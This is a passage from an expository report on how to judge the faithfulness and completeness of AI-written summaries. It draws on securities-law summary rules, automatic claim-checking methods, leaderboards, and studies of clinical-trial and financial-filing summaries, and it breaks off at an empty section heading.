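The closest American equivalent of the EU summary is the summary prospectus for mutual funds. The SEC created it in its *Enhanced Disclosure and New Prospectus Delivery Option* (2009), after complaints that full fund prospectuses were too long and complicated. The current text of the rule, Rule 498, is in *Summary Prospectuses for open-end management investment companies* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. The SEC's *Technical Amendments to Commission Rules and Forms* (2025) made only minor corrections.

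Rule 498 lets a fund send investors a summary prospectus in place of the full one. The summary must give the information required by seven items of the fund's registration form, including the fund's goals, fees, main risks and past performance, in the form's order and with almost nothing added. This information must be the same as what the fund gives under those items in the full prospectus, so the fund has little to paraphrase and few chances to introduce errors by paraphrasing.

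The rule requires the summary to give a web address that leads directly to the full prospectus, not to the fund's home page. Online readers must be able to move between the two documents through links, and anyone who asks for a paper copy must get one free within three business days.

A fund may also incorporate the full prospectus into the summary by reference. For certain liability claims, the law then treats investors as having received that information with the summary, even if they never read it. But a fund cannot use incorporation to supply information that the rule requires in the summary itself. Fees must appear in the summary, for example, while finer details can be left to a linked document. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps the summary short without letting a link replace the key facts.

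The SEC's 2008 guidance on company websites deals with summaries that companies choose to write. It warns that investors may not realise a text is incomplete if nothing marks it as a summary or shows where the details are. It suggests a clear title, a sentence of explanation, links close to the summary, and a layered design that lets readers click from an overview to the details. It also says that a disclaimer alone cannot free a company from responsibility for information it gives investors.

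With these techniques, readers learn that something is missing but not what it is. Even if Summary D were titled "Summary of our annual filing" and linked to the whole text, a bank would not learn from it that the largest customer's contract expires in March. The guidance does not list key facts. Under the guidance, leaving a material disclosure out of a summary should not automatically count as the kind of burying that would make the company's disclosure misleading.

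Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have made a rule about summaries of investment bankers' analysis in takeovers. When a company receives a takeover offer, its board usually asks bankers to estimate a range of values for the company and give an opinion on whether the price is fair. Shareholders then decide whether to accept the deal. According to Law360's *In Support of Delaware's Merger Litigation Jurisprudence*, Delaware courts were once reluctant to require even a brief account of the bankers' analysis. In Skeen v. Jo-Ann Stores (2000), the state's Supreme Court leaned towards the view that such a summary was not material to shareholders deciding whether to seek appraisal, in which a court values their shares.

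The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Pure Resources, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2002) ended that reluctance. Unocal had offered to buy the shares of Pure Resources that it did not already own, and the shareholders had to decide whether to accept. The judge, Leo Strine, held that they were entitled to a "fair summary" of the bankers' substantive work. According to a memorandum by the law firm Paul, Weiss, that summary had to cover the basic valuation exercises, the key assumptions behind them and the range of values they produced. This went beyond what federal securities rules required. Strine blocked the offer, partly because of the missing information. Delaware courts now apply the same rule when shareholders vote on mergers.

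A one-line summary saying that the bankers considered the price fair would be true and fully supported by their report, but it would be inadequate under Pure Resources because shareholders could not see what the opinion was based on. For example, a valuation that assumes 10% annual growth deserves less trust if the company has been growing at 4%. The same reasoning applies to a summary of any expert analysis, including a research paper.

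Shareholders also need to know about the bankers' own interests. In City of Sarasota Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Inovalon Holdings (2024), the company had told shareholders, in the proxy statement it sent them before the vote, that an adviser "may" provide services to firms in the buying group. According to the complaint, the adviser was already doing so. The Delaware Supreme Court found the disclosures about the advisers' conflicts inadequate and revived the lawsuit. Writing that something "may" happen can therefore mislead readers when the writer knows it is already happening.

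### Summary D under the key-information test

Suppose that the invented filing were a European prospectus and its summary were D, which gives the growth figures but leaves out the customer.

D fails. Article 7 requires the most material risks specific to the company, and D has none. The possible loss of the customer is the obvious candidate, and the filing contains no other risk that could compete with it for one of the 15 places. (D also lacks the compulsory warnings and most of the other required content, but those failures come from treating a two-sentence text as a formal document.)

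Whether investors could recover their losses is less certain. If the summary is judged against the filing, D lacks key information that the filing contains, so an investor who proved loss and met the other conditions of national law would have a claim. If the filing can fill gaps in the summary, it supplies the missing sentence and the claim probably fails. D would then break Article 7 without making anyone liable under Article 11, and the main safeguard would be the regulator, who could refuse to approve the prospectus until the company fixed the summary.

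D is easy to fix by copying the filing's last sentence into it. That adds 11 words, for a total of 25, against 28 in the filing. D is then too long to be much of a summary, but only because the filing is so short. In a real prospectus summary of seven pages, a sentence on the largest customer would take up almost no room.

The verdict still depends on judgment, because Article 7 lists categories of information and someone has to recognise that a particular fact belongs in one. The invented filing gives a percentage and a month but never calls the customer a risk. A person or model that looked for key risks only under a heading such as "Risk factors" would find nothing and might produce D without any intent to mislead.

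### What carries over to AI summaries

The EU's list of required subjects is the easiest part to borrow. A developer could instruct a model to cover certain subjects in every summary of a company filing, such as unusual items in the results and the largest risks, ranked by probability and size. A checker could then look for missing subjects without guessing what a reader would infer from the text, which is the hardest step in testing for half-truths. Each type of document would need its own list. The EU's categories suit someone deciding whether to invest, but they would annoy someone who asked a chatbot for a single figure.

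Rule 498 suggests a more cautious way for AI to summarise documents that already contain a legally required summary. A European prospectus includes an official summary of up to seven pages, for which named people or companies are responsible. A chatbot that writes its own summary from scratch may omit a risk that the company had to include. It could instead quote the official summary or use it as a checklist. This would not help with most court rulings, medical charts or ordinary quarterly reports, which have no official summary of this kind.

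Adding labels and links to AI summaries takes almost no effort, and CanLII already provides both. It would be worthwhile to follow the SEC's guidance in this way, but a summary should not omit a key fact just because it links to the ruling or filing.

The legal safeguards for these summaries are much harder to apply to AI summaries. A company writes one prospectus summary for thousands of investors, so it can afford to have lawyers check every line. A chatbot may write a summary for one person, who reads it seconds later. Nobody signs a declaration that the chatbot's summary omits nothing important, and the user may not know which instructions or model version produced it.

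A regulator doesn't approve an AI summary of a prospectus either. In the EU, the national regulator examines a prospectus for completeness, consistency and comprehensibility before the company can publish it. Under the Listing Act's definition, approval "does not concern the accuracy" of the information. For the prospectus's own summary, this roughly means checking it against the list of required contents and the rest of the prospectus, which an AI judge might be able to help with. But approval covers one fixed text, and a chatbot can give a different summary each time someone asks. A regulator could at most approve the system after testing a sample of its output.

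EU law on crypto-assets suggests that stricter liability might replace approval. Many of the white papers that describe these assets to buyers are published without a regulator's approval. ESMA notes that the crypto rules on civil liability apply directly, without the need for national laws, and can cover members of a company's management. Six respondents to its call for evidence explained this stricter approach partly by the lack of prior approval. By that logic, AI summaries would need stricter liability than prospectus summaries. The comparison is limited, though, because a crypto issuer knows its own business, while a chatbot company may know nothing about the filing except what the user pasted in.

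## Checking each claim in summaries of research papers and clinical trials

A lawyer can judge whether a prospectus summary misleads investors or leaves out a key risk, but nobody can afford to pay lawyers to read millions of AI summaries. Automatic checks mostly use the simplest of the four standards, that the source document must support every claim. Science is a hard test for that standard because a trial's conclusion may hold only for certain patients, at one dose, over a few months, and a doctor who reads a summary needs to know those limits.

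### How an automatic check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, find the passages of the source document that bear on it.
3. Ask a model whether those passages support the claim.
4. Report the share of claims that have support.

The score is a simple fraction:

supported share = claims with support ÷ all claims

Researchers call the third step natural language inference (NLI). The model classifies how a passage relates to a claim. The claim counts as supported only if the passage implies it (entailment), not if the passage rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

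Summary A of the invented filing, "Revenue rose 21%", gets the answer "contradiction". Summary B, "Revenue rose 12% because of new products", contains two claims. The growth rate has support, but the answer for the cause is "neutral". The full results are:

| Summary | Claims | With support | Share by claim | Share by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
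| C | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

A and B fail because the standard requires support for every claim. C and D get full marks, although C omits the one-time settlement and D omits the largest customer.

The last column follows Min and colleagues, who count sentences rather than claims. They define faithfulness as |S_fact| ÷ |S|, where S is the set of sentences in the summary and S_fact is the subset without factual errors. B scores 0 because its only sentence contains a factual error.

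Splitting a summary into claims is harder than it looks. D's second sentence is "Without a one-time licence settlement, growth was 4%." A careless splitter could turn this into "Growth was 4%", which the filing contradicts. A strict judge might also reject the 4% as more than a trivial inference. D would then score 75% against 100% for C, so the checker would rank the misleading summary above the honest one.

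The share can also rise without any corrections. Adding eight true but trivial claims to B would raise its score from 50% to 90% and leave the invented cause in place.

The search for passages can also miss evidence in a footnote, and the model will then report a true claim as unsupported. This is less likely with models that can read a whole filing at once.

### How the method developed

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues had people mark errors in machine-written summaries of news stories. Entailment scores matched those judgments better than the usual word-overlap measures did. FactCC, a checker from about the same time, was trained on artificial errors such as swapped names and numbers, because human-labelled errors were scarce.

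Entailment models trained on pairs of single sentences did badly on whole documents, so SummaC (2022) compared each summary sentence with each source sentence and looked for the best match. FActScore (2023) split AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", units smaller than a sentence, and checked them against Wikipedia. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could check claims about as well as GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost.

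### What a score of 98% means for a whole summary

Suppose that 98% of the claims in a model's summaries have support, and that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a summary of 20 claims contains no unsupported claim is then

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About a third of the summaries would contain at least one error. For 95% of them to have no errors, about 99.7% of claims would have to be supported.

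Real errors probably aren't independent. A model that misreads a table may get five figures wrong in one summary, which leaves fewer errors to fall in the others. With the same 2% error rate, the share of error-free summaries could be anywhere from 60% (if no summary had more than one error) to 98% (if every error fell in a summary whose claims were all wrong).

### Where the leaderboards stand

Two public leaderboards rank models by how closely they stick to a given text. One is Google's FACTS Grounding. The original version had 1,719 examples, each with a document and a request (Google DeepMind, 2024). Three AI judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) assessed every response. They first disqualified responses that failed to address the request properly, then decided whether the document supported the rest.

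A blank page would pass the claim standard, and the first stage fixes this. The first stage would not flag summary C, which is a reasonable response to a request for a short summary.

LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 13 models, with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest at 87.8%. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a second version of the test as part of a larger suite. On this version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower score suggests that the test had become harder. More surprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro came first on the suite as a whole but scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding by more than the margins of error, so a more capable model is not always more faithful.

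These scores look poor beside claim-level scores above 90%, but FACTS Grounding grades whole responses. A response with 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of support, would be fully grounded about 67% of the time, which is close to what GPT-5 achieved. (Some responses also fail at the quality stage, so the comparison is rough.)

The other leaderboard belongs to Vectara, a company that has tracked errors in AI summaries since 2023 with its own detection model, HHEM. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara last updated the board in May 2026, and the test covers more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. Vectara rebuilt the test to challenge stronger models such as GPT-5. It keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from reproducing the scores. The board also reports how often each model answers and how long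 its summaries are, which helps readers spot a model that avoids errors by writing very little.

Vectara's own researchers see limits in detectors of this kind. Their paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, an AI judge that receives examples of errors people marked in other summaries before it grades a new one.

All the models in Google's December 2025 table now have successors. The best evidence on somewhat newer models comes from Liu and colleagues, whose human readers rated summaries by people as more faithful on average than summaries by five models available in spring 2026. Liu and colleagues write that automatic checkers now detect coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a missing "not". Shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order are still difficult to detect reliably, and any of these could change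 the meaning of a trial result.

### AI judges that report too many errors or too few

A model's leaderboard score depends on the judge as well as the model. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested AI judges on short hotel highlights that a model had written from longer descriptions, in a project at the travel company trivago. The task was similar to checking summaries of clinical trials, because the judge had to mark anything in the highlight that was wrong, misleading or impossible to check against the description.

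Two groups of people marked 320 and 315 errors in the highlights. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, while Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. A company relying on GPT-4o would have thought its highlights much worse than they were, and one relying on o3-mini would have thought them nearly free of errors. Asking the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct highlight, made them report more errors.

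The human labels were also poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who examined 60 of the marked errors found nothing wrong in 32. The true number of errors was therefore probably lower than either group's count, so GPT-4o was even further off than it seems, and o3-mini's low count may have been closer to the truth.

Schmidtová and colleagues compared simpler methods with human judgments on a separate set of highlights, using correlations where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A recent entailment model reached 0.67 and an older one only 0.08. Counting the words that the highlight shared with the description reached 0.63. Word counts would be a poor choice for trial results, because "did" and "did not" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

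AI judges also differ in how they rate their own summaries. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 rated its own more harshly. For English summaries, the four judges they tested had correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 with people's faithfulness scores. FACTS Grounding averages the scores of judges from three companies, which should reduce such biases but can't remove an error that all three judges share.

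These judges are old now, and newer ones may be better. Liu and colleagues used their five models from 2026 as judges and excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges agreed with human readers that human-written summaries were more faithful. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges can find a single false sentence in a summary.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

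Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Take 1,000 claims, of which 20 lack support. A checker that catches 90% of the unsupported claims flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it adds 49 false alarms. The share of its 67 flags that are right is

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, compares detectors at false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%, because false alarms use up reviewers' limited time. If the checker still caught 90% of the errors, about 65% of its flags would be right at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 11% at 15%. In practice, a detector that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more errors.

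Pawar and colleagues studied how to detect errors without a trusted source document. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This almost never worked on their set of synthetic financial texts, because in 99% of the cases where the model was wrong, its repeated answers all had the same meaning. Repeating the question is therefore a poor substitute for checking the source when one is available.

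A checker whose flags are right only 27% of the time can still be worth using. A reviewer who reads the 67 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 can find 18 of the 20 errors. Correcting those 18 leaves two errors per 1,000 claims, so about 96% of 20-claim summaries contain no errors, again assuming errors are independent.

That calculation assumes the reviewer judges each flag correctly. Min and colleagues examined an earlier dataset whose annotators saw an AI verdict before giving their own. Of those annotators' mistakes, 95% matched the AI verdict. Min and colleagues instead showed their annotators one AI argument that the sentence was faithful, another that it wasn't, and a third model's review of both. These annotators' labels were 93% accurate, compared with 80% in the earlier dataset.

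Letting software delete every flagged claim without review would be risky. If a checker wrongly flagged the sentence in D about 4% growth, deleting it would turn D into C, which scores 100% but misleads readers about growth.

### Clinical trial summaries for three audiences

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) applied this kind of checking to summaries of 200 completed trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. There were 146 trials on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for healthcare providers, one for patients and one for payers (the insurers and other bodies that decide which treatments to cover), giving 1,800 summaries in total.

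The models received seven fields from each trial's record, including the number of participants, the treatments and the results. Their instructions were to write 150 to 200 words, use only information from the record and acknowledge missing data.

One annotator scored 51 of the summaries against their records on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). There were six dimensions:

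- Factual accuracy: effect sizes, percentages and other numbers are correct.
- Outcome coverage: the trial's primary outcomes are present, with no key omissions.
- Risk and safety: side effects appear accurately and in proportion.
- Statistical integrity: significance and confidence intervals are correct.
- Unsupported claims: nothing goes beyond what the trial data support.
- Selective reporting: good and bad findings are in balance.

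The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy and about 2.7 on both selective reporting and statistical integrity. At least 23 of the 51 summaries must therefore have received the lowest possible mark for unsupported claims, even though the instructions had banned outside information.

Some of these claims may have been true. Williams gives the example of a sentence explaining how a drug works when the record doesn't, which a patient might find helpful. Ding and colleagues would call such a sentence Out-Dependent rather than fabricated, but the annotator's score doesn't distinguish the two. Either kind could be a problem for a payer deciding whether a trial justifies a drug's cost, because the payer may mistake the addition for a trial finding.

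Scores were similar across the three audiences, though the patient summaries scored slightly lower on unsupported claims. The three models also had broadly similar scores, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than GPT-4o. With 51 summaries and one annotator, the study could have missed real differences between models.

Williams then tried to improve the summaries by giving the models more evidence. For each trial, a search system picked ten of 13,746 abstracts linked to trials in the registry, using a database of the drugs and diseases they mention. The models then wrote all 1,800 summaries again, with instructions to use the abstracts only as background.

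An NLI model scored both sets of summaries. The average entailment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0125, from about 0.19 to about 0.20. The share of sentences that the model counted as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. These gains were statistically significant with 1,800 pairs of summaries, but few readers would notice them.

The gains probably don't mean much. Among the 51 annotated summaries, the correlation between the entailment score and the annotator's mark for unsupported claims was −0.06, or effectively zero. The study therefore can't show whether the abstracts reduced unsupported claims, its main problem. The abstracts could even have increased them, since they gave the models more outside material.

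Williams explains the missing correlation by noting that a plausible addition doesn't contradict the record. But a working entailment test would give such a sentence a low score, because the record doesn't imply it. The checker's weakness is a likelier explanation. It was a small version of DeBERTa, from the same family as the older model that reached a correlation of only 0.08 on hotel highlights. A stronger checker might have detected many of the unsupported claims.

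### Conclusions broader than the study

A summary can also go beyond its source without adding a new fact, by stating a result too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on this, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 4,900 AI summaries, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 based on 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

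- A result about particular participants becomes a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present, so that "did not increase" becomes "does not increase".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One paper found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug given weekly at one of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

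Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the AI summaries would. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

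The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate a finding, so AI summaries might do better when compared with press releases.

The odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled when the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, compared with a plain request for a summary. On 100 medical abstracts, DeepSeek added a net 26 broad conclusions with the plain prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. The net number rose from 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

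Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may behave like people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

The study counts changes of wording without assessing whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so some of its examples look minor. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

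*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements differently. A sentence like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can therefore mislead some readers even if it informs others.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones in the study. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 added broad conclusions far more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2 did. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most other new models, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test using models from late 2026.

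The nearest evidence from 2026 is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's trial summaries contained unsupported claims, much as the older models' summaries did, and Liu and colleagues' readers found spring 2026 models less faithful than human writers. Neither study measured how broad the conclusions were. The problem may well persist, but the 2025 rates can't be applied to current models.

Researchers often hedge less in their abstracts than in the body of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports a test of one model on papers from a small set of journals. The model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, though only in some fields. A summary can therefore match an abstract exactly and still overstate the paper, and a checker needs the full paper to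 catch this.

### How a dropped qualifier passes a claim check

Dropping a qualifier can create an unsupported claim, depending on the logic of the sentence. "Some patients over 65 improved" implies "some patients improved", so a summary can safely leave out the age, but "all patients over 65 improved" doesn't imply "all patients improved". A statement with no quantifier, such as "the drug helps patients", could mean "some", "most" or "all". If an AI judge takes it to mean "some", the claim passes because the paper supports that reading, but a doctor who takes it to mean "most" may prescribe the drug to a 30-year-old.

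A qualifier is even easier to lose when it has its own sentence. If a paper reports that only 40 people took part and the summary leaves that out, the checker has no claim about the number of participants to test. Summary C leaves out the settlement in the same way.

Finer labels can catch some of these cases. The prompt for an AI judge in *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language health summaries, includes a "partially supported" label for claims that are too broad or too strong for the evidence. LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide would probably earn that label. A checker could give such claims half credit:

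adjusted share = (fully supported + ½ × partially supported) ÷ all claims

*RIGOURATE* (2026) grades how far a scientific claim overstates its evidence. More overstated claims tended to use more words of certainty, such as "will", "completely" and "exactly". A checker could therefore look for such words in the summary that have no counterpart in the source.

Neither method would catch summary C, whose claims are neither too broad nor too strong.

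Many annotation schemes deliberately exclude omissions from faithfulness. The annotators for Min and colleagues chose among four kinds of error: information from outside the source, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and sentences that contradict the source. Omissions affected only a separate completeness score. This design is sensible because no summary could pass if every omission counted as an error. Having two scores also lets a developer see whether a model invents facts or chooses them badly.

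Annotators agreed more about omissions than about false claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.79 when deciding whether a key fact appeared in the summary and 0.58 when looking for errors. However, they were given a list of key facts, so they didn't have to make the harder decision about which facts were important.

Williams includes outcome coverage and selective reporting in faithfulness, so the same summary can get different results under the two schemes. Suppose a trial summary correctly reports that a drug shrank tumours but omits that it damaged some patients' hearts. It could score 100% for faithfulness under Min and colleagues' scheme, but it would lose marks for safety and selective reporting under Williams's.

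## Whether summaries of company filings change investment decisions

The fourth standard is whether a reader would make the same decision from the summary as from the full filing, while checks for supported claims and key information cover the summary's text.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to AI summaries of nearly 600 corporate disclosures. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the investment decision changed for almost a third of the quarterly reports. But the decisions came from language models, and investors may react differently.

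### Information fidelity, flips and distance

Lee and colleagues measure what they call information fidelity. A summary has high information fidelity if it leaves a reader with nearly the same beliefs as the source document would.

The researchers use a decision model as the reader. This language model estimates from a text how the company's shares will perform over the next quarter. It assigns probabilities to three outcomes: "bear" (a return below −5%), "neutral" (between −5% and +5%) and "bull" (above +5%). The most likely outcome counts as its decision. The model reads each text three times, and the researchers average the answers.

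The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which the decision changes:

flip rate = documents whose decision changes ÷ all documents

Suppose five companies' full reports lead to the decisions bull, bull, neutral, bear and neutral, while their summaries lead to bull, neutral, neutral, bear and bull. Two of the five decisions differ, so the flip rate is 40%.

Beliefs can also move without changing the decision. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far they move. Write p_s(v) for the probability of outcome v after reading the source, and p_c(v) for its probability after reading the compressed text:

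TVD = ½ × Σ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

The sum runs over the three outcomes. The result is the amount of probability that has shifted from some outcomes to others, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). With made-up probabilities, the invented filing might give:

| Text | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Decision | TVD from the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filing | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Bear | 0 |
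| Summary C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Bull | 0.40 |
| Summary D | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Neutral | 0.25 |

For C, the differences are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.40, and half their sum is 0.40. D is closer to the filing but still reverses the decision, because its reader doesn't know about the customer. D passed the half-truth test and the claim check, so this standard is stricter than both in this example.

A flipped decision doesn't always mean the probabilities changed much. If the source gives probabilities of 0.39 for neutral and 0.41 for bull, and the summary swaps them, the decision flips with a total variation distance (TVD) of only 0.02. A summary that raises bull from 0.50 to 0.80 has a TVD of 0.30 but doesn't change the decision.

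### How often the decision changed

The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They consisted of 300 MD&A sections, the parts of quarterly reports where management discusses the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present the results and take questions from analysts. Cooley reports that 60% of institutional investors in the auditors' survey regularly used AI to analyse call transcripts.

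OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini summarized each document in 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then made the investment decisions. Both were told to ignore share prices and anything else they knew about the company.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had each decision model reread the full source. Rereading alone changed 7.0% of decisions on report sections and 5.7% on calls, compared with 31.5% and 24.9% with the summaries. The average TVD on report sections was 0.050 with rereading and 0.153 with summaries.

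Inconsistency between readings of the same text can't explain most of this gap. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), an investment strategist's commentary on the study, reports that Gemini changed about 11% of its decisions when it reread the same report sections. The two models averaged 7.0%, so Claude must have changed about 3%. Yet replacing the sections with summaries changed 29.9% of Claude's decisions and 33.0% of Gemini's.

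The flips include moves from neutral to bull, so Klement's description of them as moves between buying and selling is misleading. Klement also misleadingly treats them as a problem of hallucination, since a summary can cause a flip without containing a false statement.

When the researchers varied summary length from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents, even the longest summaries flipped decisions much more often than rereading did. Software that shortens a text by deleting words that carry little information did much worse than a written summary. One such program, LLMLingua, flipped about half of the decisions on report sections and 60% of those on calls.

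The choice of summariser also affected decisions. When four models summarised the same documents, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. Some summaries made the decision model's judgements of a company more optimistic, and others made them more pessimistic. Two investors who use different chatbots could therefore form opposite impressions of a company from the same filing.

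A reader of Klement's post reasonably objected that the study used cheap, lightweight models. Stronger models might well choose facts better, but a firm that summarises thousands of filings has good reason to pick a cheap model, so the result is still relevant to practice.

### Headlines without their context

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each source into individual facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how an investor should read a headline fact, such as a comparison with last year, an offsetting cost, or a warning that a gain won't recur. The third group is boilerplate.

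Context made up 25% of the facts in the report sections but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. In 20 bullets, that is about two context facts, compared with five in a proportional selection. Summary C also drops context, keeping the growth figure but omitting the settlement.

The instructions may have contributed to the loss of context. The plain prompt required exactly one fact or figure in each bullet, so including a caveat took up a bullet that could have gone to a headline figure. An ordinary paragraph can attach the caveat to the figure in about six words, so prose summaries might lose less context than these did.

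The researchers then tested whether the missing context caused the flips. They took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added back the context facts that the summariser had dropped, and ran the decision model on the result. On report sections, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing restored it in 16% to 19%, so a longer text recovers some decisions whatever it contains. Context accounted for roughly another 20 percentage points.

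The contrast was weaker for earnings calls, at 33% for context against 19% to 27% for the placebos. The transcripts were shorter, so more of their context had already survived.

This is good evidence that missing context causes some of the flips, with two caveats. The labelling prompt told the model to check whether removing a fact would change how the decision model read a headline, so facts with that label should affect decisions almost by definition. Also, even with the context restored, 63% of the flipped decisions on report sections stayed wrong by this standard. Lost headline facts, a change of emphasis or randomness could account for those.

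### Asking for qualifiers and auditing rival summaries

The simpler of the two remedies is a better prompt. It keeps the 20-bullet limit but tells the model to include the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact needed to interpret each point. Lee and colleagues call this contextualization.

The other remedy, agentic context compression, adds an audit:

1. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each write a summary with the contextualization prompt.
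2. An AI agent looks for places where the summaries disagree.
3. It searches the source for the relevant words and reads short passages around them, making at least four such checks.
4. It chooses the summary with less overclaiming. If they are about equal, it chooses the one that covers more of the important passages.

The agent can't edit the summary it chooses. In early trials, its edits tended to break the context that the summary had preserved.

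| Text the decision model read | Flips, report sections | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary with qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited summary | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement on report sections came from the new prompt. On calls, the prompt's improvement over the plain summary was small enough to be chance. The audit's further gain over the prompt wasn't statistically significant on either type of document. Auditing raised the total model cost for the 300 report sections from $6.69 with plain summaries to only $9.07, or from about two cents a document to three.

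The qualifiers may not account for all of the better prompt's advantage. That prompt also stated that another model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the summariser's bullets, and it included an instruction to preserve the source's direction and confidence. The plain prompt gave no purpose. Describing the decision may have helped as much as requesting context. Either way, an investor can apply this by telling the chatbot what they are trying to decide.

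One example from the audit is an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the defence company. Management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, was fluid and couldn't yet be quantified. It also warned that it couldn't rule out further problems with older programmes, despite the charges it had already taken on them. GPT-5.4-mini wrote, "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside", and omitted the warning about the older programmes. DeepSeek's summary kept both qualifications. The agent chose DeepSeek's version without knowing how any decision model had reacted. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish when it read GPT-5.4-mini's.

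A strict claim check might have caught the sentence calling Golden Dome the main new opportunity, since management had not ranked it that way, but not the missing warning.

The audit starts from disagreements between summaries, so it can miss omissions they share. If both summaries of the invented filing left out the customer, the agent would have no reason to search for it. Adding more summarisers would help only if they left out different things.

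### What human investors do with summaries

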